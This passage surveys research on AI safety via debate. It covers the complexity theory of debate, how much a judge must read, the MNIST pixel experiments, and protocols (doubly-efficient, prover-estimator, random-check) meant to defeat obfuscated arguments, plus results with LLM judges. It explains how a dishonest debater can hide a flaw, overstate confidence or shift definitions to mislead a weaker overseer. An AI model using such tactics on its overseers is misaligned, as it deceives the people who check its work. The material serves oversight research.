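To estimate how much debate could expand the range of questions a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual mathematical criterion for a feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the table, q is the question, x and y are statements, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

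| Who helps the judge | Condition for the answer "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| One adviser | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, many statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

A judge working alone can answer only questions it can work out itself. With an adviser, it can also answer questions by checking evidence the adviser supplies, such as values that make a logical formula true. With two debaters, Alice wins if she finds a statement that the judge accepts whatever her opponent, Bob, replies. For example, a judge who can compare only two destinations at a time couldn't confirm alone that Alaska is the best of thousands, but if Alice claims it is, Bob will name a better one if it exists.

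Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate solves every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time checker back to work on computation from 1981.

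Counting primes shows how a debate can settle a question that the judge could not. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to split the count in two, and Bob picks the half that is wrong:

| Claim in dispute | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
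| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up, then that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Debating the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 halvings, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰ steps, roughly a million billion. Halving also works for checking a long simulation, but not if each step involves chance. In that case, Alice could choose a series of accidents that are each plausible but lead to a very improbable outcome.

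Optimal play is a strong assumption, because it means that neither debater ever misses a winning statement. Bob needs to count the primes in a half to know whether it is wrong. Suppose Alice can count them and Bob can only guess. Alice could add one prime to the total and keep the error in a single half at every split. Bob would then have to guess the wrong half correctly every time, which would happen in one debate out of 16 in the small example and practically never over 100 halvings.

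Training can only approximate optimal play, and no theory guarantees that self-play will get close to it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. Equal skill doesn't guarantee that the honest debater wins either, because debaters with limited computing power can produce obfuscated arguments. For a narrower range of problems, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the debater with the right answer can win with limited computation.

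The theorem also allows a different judge program for each problem, and that program never makes a mistake. Developers can't choose human judges this way, so the result shows what debate could achieve with a suitable judge, not what people can judge. The 2018 paper calls the comparison an analogy.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Human judges' time may limit debate even if the right side always wins. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload as Debate Query Complexity (DQC), the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does.

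Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the list or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three of Alice's bits: the gate's output and its two inputs. Therefore

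DQC ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits of a transcript that contains more than a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. Their proof has Alice write out the judge's computation in the same way. The exact class of problems is PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge some fixed advice for each input length. If every bit of the input can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because there are at most 2^ℓ positions that a judge reading ℓ bits could ever look at, even if each choice depends on the bits already read. Letting the judge read at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by no more than three bits.

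The paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is too low as a general estimate, because 20 is log₂ of a million, which is the minimum. The number of queries that the proof guarantees will be enough also depends on the size of the circuit. A circuit with a trillion gates would take 43, which is still very few.

But the number of bits a judge reads is a poor measure of human effort. The judge in the proof applies a known rule to three bits and never misreads them. A person who reads one sentence of a long argument may need the rest to understand it, and may still misjudge it. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so little reading, and whether the bound holds when the debaters have limited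 computing power or when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't exploit.

### Choices in designing a debate

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead assign one debater a wrong answer. Every debate then tests the judge against a lie, but this setup can't show how often a model would lie if it could choose its answer.

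A debate can give the judge two competing answers or just one. With two, the judge can pick the better supported answer without being certain that it is right. Judging a single answer, as in the design used by Elasky and colleagues, suits tasks where the answer has no obvious rival, such as writing a long program. But the critic never has to defend an alternative, so objections are easy to raise and may make the judge doubt good answers.

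When debaters take turns, each can reply to the other's latest point, but nobody can reply to the last speaker. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoids alternating turns because of earlier evidence that judges can favour the second speaker. Its debaters write at the same time and see only the previous rounds, and the researchers swap the order of the arguments to offset position bias. Irving and colleagues suggest judging two debates with the speaking order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading, or giving one side bonus points, as Go does for the player who moves second.

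**Number of rounds.** More rounds let a dispute narrow further, but they take more of the judge's time. To measure what the later rounds add, Elasky and colleagues compare a full debate with one that stops after the critic's opening message. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit came from that first message. It also helps to ask for the judge's opinion after every statement, because a debate hasn't settled the question if its last statement still reverses the verdict.

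In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters argue about a story that the judge can't read, so the judge needs some way to check their claims. The software highlights passages that a debater has copied exactly from the story. The judge can trust that these words are real, although a true quotation can still mislead out of context. A limit on the number of quoted characters keeps the debaters from showing the judge the whole story.

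**Questions.** In the same study, the judge can ask questions in every round and decides when to stop. Each extra round lowers the judge's score by 0.05 points, which discourages continuing when there is little left to learn. Consultancy can also allow questions, which makes it a stronger comparison than a one-sided speech.

Debaters can also question each other. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a form of cross-examination that came out of work at OpenAI in 2019 and is meant to catch debaters who shift their definitions. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first half, Alice lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Either list looks fine alone, but together they count 5 twice. Cross-examination lets Bob ask an earlier copy of Alice what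 "between" means and quote the reply. That copy doesn't know which half Bob will challenge.

### The sparse-pixel experiments

Language models in 2018 weren't good enough to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see the whole image, and one argues for the true digit while the other argues for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels, which they can't fake. The judge, a small image classifier, sees only the revealed pixels. In OpenAI's example, the image is a 5 and the liar argues for 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would share, and the honest debater reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

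A search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels, so the experiment approximates very strong play without training any debaters. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the honest debater's win rate in debate:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to adapt | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

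In the last column, the program tried all nine false digits on each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest debater still did much better there, because a liar who has named a digit can't switch to another one that fits the pixels already revealed. Moving second also helped. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. Most successful lies were 8s and 9s, probably because the debaters could reveal only the pixels that make up the digit, so the honest debater couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

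These results compare debate only with randomly chosen pixels, so they don't show whether an opponent is needed. A single adviser choosing the pixels might have helped the judge as much.

A 2026 reworking of the experiment tests this by adding consultancy. It divides each image into 36 squares and shows the judge four. In consultancy, Alice names a class, such as a digit or a type of clothing, and chooses all four squares. In debate, Bob chooses two of the four to lower the judge's confidence in Alice's class. Alice is not assigned the correct class, so she names whichever class will score best with the judge. The table shows how often that class was correct under perfect play, with a judge trained only on random squares. The "altered" images lack the simplest statistical differences between classes.

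| Images | No selection (average over all sets of four squares) | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points. A consultant choosing freely can find the rare sets of squares on which the judge is confidently wrong, and Bob's squares make this harder. But averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of squares did about as well as debate. Bob therefore seems to have protected the judge from manipulation without helping it recognise more images.

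Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the squares that each arrangement produced and showed it the class Alice had named. On the digits, Alice's class was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 93.4% to 94.1% in debates where each side revealed its two squares together. On the altered clothing images, it was right 75.5% of the time in consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% in those debates. Debates that alternated single squares did worse on both sets of images. The judge had learned to accept Alice's class almost every time, but it rejected the class often enough to keep Alice mostly honest.

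The reworking also found a drawback to letting both debaters choose their answers. When Bob had to name a class straight after Alice, he often named the same one, so their scores cancelled out and neither had a reason to reveal anything useful. On the digits, a judge that couldn't see their claims was right 58% of the time, compared with 61% for a judge shown random squares. The judge's accuracy rose to 88% when Bob named a class only after both sides had revealed their squares.

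Images may be an unfavourable test for debate. Random squares already give the judge some evidence of the right class, and revealing a square doesn't help the judge reason about what it shows. Debate might help more on problems where the judge has the evidence but not the time or ability to work through it.

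## Arguments too costly to refute, and protocols designed against them

Real debaters have limited time and computing power, so they can miss flaws that a perfect debater would find. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find within those limits, even for an opponent as capable as its author. The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to tell which step fails.

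Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued over physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but probably not answer the question themselves.

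Dishonest debaters also had simpler tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. To prevent evasive answers, the team made each debater list definite claims and continued the debate on one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters could also look better by being overconfident. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%, the dishonest debater looks better 98% of the time. The team therefore scored debaters on how accurate their probabilities were instead of counting wins. None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, which the team could construct for every physics question it was studying.

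### How to hide a flaw from everyone

The author of an obfuscated argument doesn't need to know where its flaw is. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims: A is true, and A implies F. One of these must be false, but to know which, Bob would have to know whether A is true. Alice then supports each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

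| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "B implies A" holds, then A | A and B are both false |
| If C, then "A implies F" | A and C are both true |
| If "C implies that A implies F" holds, then "A implies F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims. Bob knows that one of them is false, but any claim he picks has a 99.9% chance of being true.

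Factoring gives a more familiar example. When a number is the product of two very large primes, a quick test shows it isn't prime, but finding the factors is practically impossible. Alice can divide the numbers up to that number's square root into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows one range must contain one, but to find it he would have to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano use a similar example and doubt that it would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no such clue in the physics arguments.

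Bob could tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that together these chances are enough to reject the argument. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison, less than half of the argument took about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. An expert may have excellent grounds for an answer, such as long experience with similar problems, but be unable to turn them into steps that a layperson can check.

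Barnes and Christiano show that people can write obfuscated arguments about ordinary scientific questions, but they give no figures for how often these arguments won. They also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. That requires the argument to be either short enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Each of the protocols that followed relies on one of these properties.

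### Doubly-efficient debate: writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires Alice to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names one step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because Bob has enough compute to check every step himself.

The name refers to how little work both the honest debater and the judge have to do. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power while using an amount of computation that grows only slightly faster than T. The number of questions put to human judges doesn't grow with T.

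Because people disagree, the paper also covers human judgments that involve chance. In its example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. For one study, she estimates a 75% chance that a person would see such a flaw. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. If he doesn't, the program excludes the study with 75% probability. Both debaters contribute to the random number that decides this, so Alice can't choose the outcome.

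Errors too small for the raters to detect could still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probabilities of individual judgments change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ, for some number K. The raters' work grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

The number of judgments can be very large even if it doesn't grow with the argument's length. For K = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million samples (192 × 150² × log 100) to settle one disputed step. A tighter analysis might greatly reduce this number.

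The main limitation is that a complete argument has to exist and be short enough for the debaters to write. In software, Alice would have to document every piece of her program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The 2018 proposal was meant to avoid this by having the debaters expand only the part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate: betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to expanding one part of the argument at a time, but they no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Bob, the "estimator", only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice, the "prover", has to show that his estimates are wrong. After Alice has answered the question and Bob has estimated the probability that the answer is yes, each round works as follows:

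1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each possible combination of answers to the sub-claims is.
3. The program works out what these new estimates imply for the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
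4. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 20 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 95% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 5 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, his estimate will be off by about a quarter of a percentage point. Alice can't demonstrate a large error, so she earns very little reward, and Bob never has to find the flaw.

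An honest Alice could face the same problem. If all 20 sub-claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still give each a 95% chance of being true and insist that one is false. Alice can again show only that his estimate for any one sub-claim is off by 5 points. The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For the argument that needs all 20 sub-claims, ρ is 20, because a 5% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong. For a conclusion that follows the majority of studies, with two thirds in favour, ρ is 4.

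The guarantee has two parts. If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable, honesty earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds, whatever Bob does. If she often lies, there is a Bob, using somewhat more computation than she does, who can hold her to

average reward ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. The second part doesn't require stability. The protocol may therefore reject a true but fragile argument, but Alice can't profit from a false one by making it fragile. Mathematical proofs tend to be fragile, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims to a proof checker and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

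The guarantee requires strict conditions. For Alice to be guaranteed to answer 95% of questions correctly with ρ = 4 and d = 3, she must be able to answer every sub-claim and have a stable argument on all but about four questions in 100,000. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims. The proof also uses the true answers to construct Bob's estimates. It shows that a good enough Bob exists for any given Alice, but training would have to find him some other way.

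The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### An attempt to train small models this way

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, to play Alice and Bob. Questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages often several thousand words long. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge. They checked each final claim several times, and the majority verdict decided it.

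Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In every iteration, Bob learned by comparing his estimates with the stronger models' verdicts on the sub-claims. This helped him more directly than the protocol does, because the protocol's rewards depend on an outside verdict only in the last round. Alice learned from her rewards in every fifth iteration, so she was updated at most 20 times.

Neither model improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in his probabilities kept fluctuating. Alice's average reward remained mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the original model barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters, trained for longer, did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob's probabilities were all close to 50%.

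Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way reinforcement learning changes a model, rather than to a lack of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. They describe comparisons with ordinary debate and with answering directly but report no accuracy figures for them, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

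The experiment barely tests the theorem, which concerns debaters that can answer their own sub-claims and have finished learning. Alice couldn't write coherent sub-claims and barely learned. The results do show that the right rewards are not enough to get small models started. Guan and Hou suggest training Bob on a cleaned-up set of sub-claims before the two models compete.

### Random checks of robust arguments

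Li and colleagues keep the requirement of stability but replace Bob's estimates with random checks. The debaters agree at the start on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the majority decides". Each round then works as follows:

1. Alice divides the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. Her answers have to support what she said about the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
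3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice wins if her answer matches the verdict.

Suppose a claim about social science is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random will reveal an error with a probability of at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4, even if Bob doesn't know which papers she is wrong about.

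A paper may itself be too complicated for a person to judge, so Alice has to defend it with another 99 sub-claims, and one of those with 99 more. At depth 3, Bob has to hit a wrong answer three times in a row, which happens with a probability of at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. Running the whole debate n times catches Alice at least once with a probability of at least

1 − (63/64)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 190 runs. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 final claims.

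Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If she is wrong about just one of them, the conclusion is false, and a random check finds that paper with probability 1/50. At depth 3, the probability falls to 1 in 125,000, and a 95% chance of catching her would take about 374,000 runs. Instead of requiring that many runs, the protocol lets Bob show that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers do support the claim.

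The sensitivity measure, fractional block sensitivity, extends this reasoning to other rules for combining sub-claims. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. In the first example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, and in the second, each of the 50 gets a weight of 1, for a total of 50. Bob then picks one sub-claim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. If the total weight of all sub-claims is at most ρ, Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

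This sensitivity is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, so both protocols work on the same problems. The new protocol gives a stronger guarantee. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The new guarantee also holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't trained any models.

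They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. If the sensitivity is 4 at every step, the depth is 3 and all the final claims are different, Bob and the judge together need at least 58 answers to be right 95% of the time, whereas each of the 190 runs uses one.

Bob hardly argues in this protocol. He has to understand how the sub-claims fit together, but he doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. For some robust computations, an opponent may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct protocols in which a single model convinces the checker. One of their constructions requires that the result stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments it uses are wrong.

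These protocols can't verify fragile arguments that are too long to write out in full. They also need a rule for how sub-claims combine, and outside mathematics people often disagree about that rule. Li and colleagues suggest that further progress might come from using Bob's own ability to solve problems, or from knowing more about human judgment than just the answers people give to questions.

### When the judge is wrong

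The random-check protocol also assumes that the judge is right about the final claim. In the example above, one loss in 190 runs is enough to reject Alice's answer. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one run 85% of the time. Bob could require more than one loss before rejecting her, but he would then need many more runs to tell an honest Alice, who would lose 1% of them, from a dishonest one, who might lose only 2.5%.

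Repetition helps only if the judge's errors are random. If most people share a bias, asking more people only confirms the wrong verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged debates more accurately when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, but no kind of reasoning protected them from the biases under study.

Juries of models have the same weakness, because their members tend to be wrong on the same cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of judges in single-model juries on one benchmark.

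Irving (2025), in a post for the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a protocol for a judge who is systematically wrong on a small share of questions, when nobody knows which. Before the debate, Bob commits to a way of marking questions where he thinks the judge can't be trusted. He may mark at most a share ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to those with his own. If Alice can win anyway, her argument doesn't depend on any set of judgments that small. For debaters with unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists.

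A list of all the marked questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting the copy every time. The program also tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it isn't marking too many. But Bob would have to prepare for every question that might arise, which could be very hard.

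It is also unclear which questions ε should refer to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions in the other 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debates reach would avoid this problem, but researchers would still have to show that judges are reliable on those questions.

In the discussion of the post, one participant raised the opposite worry, that the questions about a particular topic may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could mark every one of them and defeat a true argument. Someone replied that ε could be raised until the system stops being useful, then lowered a little. That would set ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

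Judges' errors cause further harm when models learn from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of d × k mistakes, where d is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner would make with a perfect judge (see the first section). They also prove that a learner that makes some of its choices at random can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16 × k × d.

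Debate may fail even with a perfect judge if Bob has the wrong goal. In one example, the debaters, Alice and Bob, face the same question repeatedly. Alice picks one of two answers and one of two arguments. One argument is decisive, so if she uses it, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, weaker argument, the judge gives whichever answer Bob's reply points to. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob then fails to object, she wins, has no reason to change, and repeats the mistake forever.

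Bob would fail to object only if his goal gave him no reason to, as happens when he tries to minimise his worst-case losses. In the worst case, Alice always has an irrefutable argument, so he loses every debate whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only his regret, meaning the losses he could have avoided. With this goal, he challenges every answer she gives, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she settles on the right answer.

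In another example, even debaters that minimise regret can be wrong on half of all questions, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperation deserves more attention as a training method. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, which an overseer can't assume. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't reward two models for reaching them together. The example shows that opposition can slow learning, but not how to train models without it when their goals are in doubt.

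Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) add in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't constrain everything else a debate's transcript conveys to the judge.

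## When debate helps a weaker model judge

Models can already debate from written instructions, without the training that the theorems assume, so researchers can measure whether an ordinary judge rules more accurately after a debate than without one.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested this on 128 questions from each of nine question sets. Each question had two answers, one right and one wrong. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. All of these models are now several generations old.

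In three of the nine sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and a tool checked which of their quotations came from it. In five others, on subjects such as maths, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth set used questions about images, which everyone could also see. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

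Debate beat consultancy in all three groups. The comparison with a judge answering alone was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

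GPT-3.5's gain with nothing hidden is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.037 and testing four judges gave four chances to get such a result by luck. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference.

### Missing text and missing skill

Suppose a judge that hasn't read a story is asked why a character sold her house. Without help, it can only guess. A debater can supply the missing fact by quoting the line in which she says she needed money for her brother's trial. The judge then has most of what it needs to answer, and the quotation tool guarantees that the line is in the story.

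Suppose the question is whether a proof is valid. The judge already has the whole proof but may lack the skill to follow it. A debater can point to a suspicious step, but no tool confirms that the step fails, so the judge has to work that out. It may be no better at following the objection than at following the proof.

The 2024 results fit this distinction. In the tasks with a hidden article, every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the article itself, so debate only partly replaced the text. That can still be useful, since a person overseeing a model that has read a million lines of code won't have time to read them all. But Kenton and colleagues expect very capable AI systems to keep an advantage over people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to information, and hiding an article doesn't test whether debate can make up for a gap in reasoning or knowledge.

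Results with newer models are still mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology, with no source text that the judge couldn't see. GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

### When the models choose their own answers

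Kenton and colleagues also looked at the debates and consultancies in which a model argued for the answer it would have chosen. On text questions with nothing hidden, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to side with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where a second model argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

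A debate that leads the judge to catch more errors but reject more right answers can lower accuracy even when it improves oversight. Suppose a consultant gives 100 answers, 84 of them right. A judge that agrees with the consultant 95% of the time, whether or not the answer is right, judges about 81 answers correctly and catches one of the 16 errors. If a debate makes it accept 85% of the right answers and catch half of the wrong ones, it judges only 79 correctly but catches eight errors. In the actual tests, the weaker judges were less accurate with open debate than with open consultancy, while the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both on questions where nothing was hidden from it.

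Most changes to the format had little effect. Three rounds were no better than one, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict tended to lower its accuracy or make no difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning in the debate. They also suggest that developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates, which would favour a judge that answers without seeing a debate.

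### Five pairs of models on code and logic

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks where the judge sees the same material as the debaters, using newer models and harder problems. The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, where an answer is right if the program passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must produce the next grid exactly.

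In each of the five pairs, a stronger model acted as generator and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer acted as judge. The stronger models solved 61% to 74% of the problems on their own. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming problems but only 13% and 29% of the puzzles.

After reading the generator's answer, the critic opens by agreeing or disagreeing and explaining why. Both then write two rounds of speeches before the judge rules. The baseline is open consultancy on the same answer. Two shorter formats leave out the speeches, so the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's opening. The table gives the judge's macro-F1:

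| Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| **Logic** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
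| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three model pairs. It made no detectable difference on the other two, though the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 3 to 5 points. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain on the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points, so Elasky and colleagues give the overall range as 7 to 16 points.

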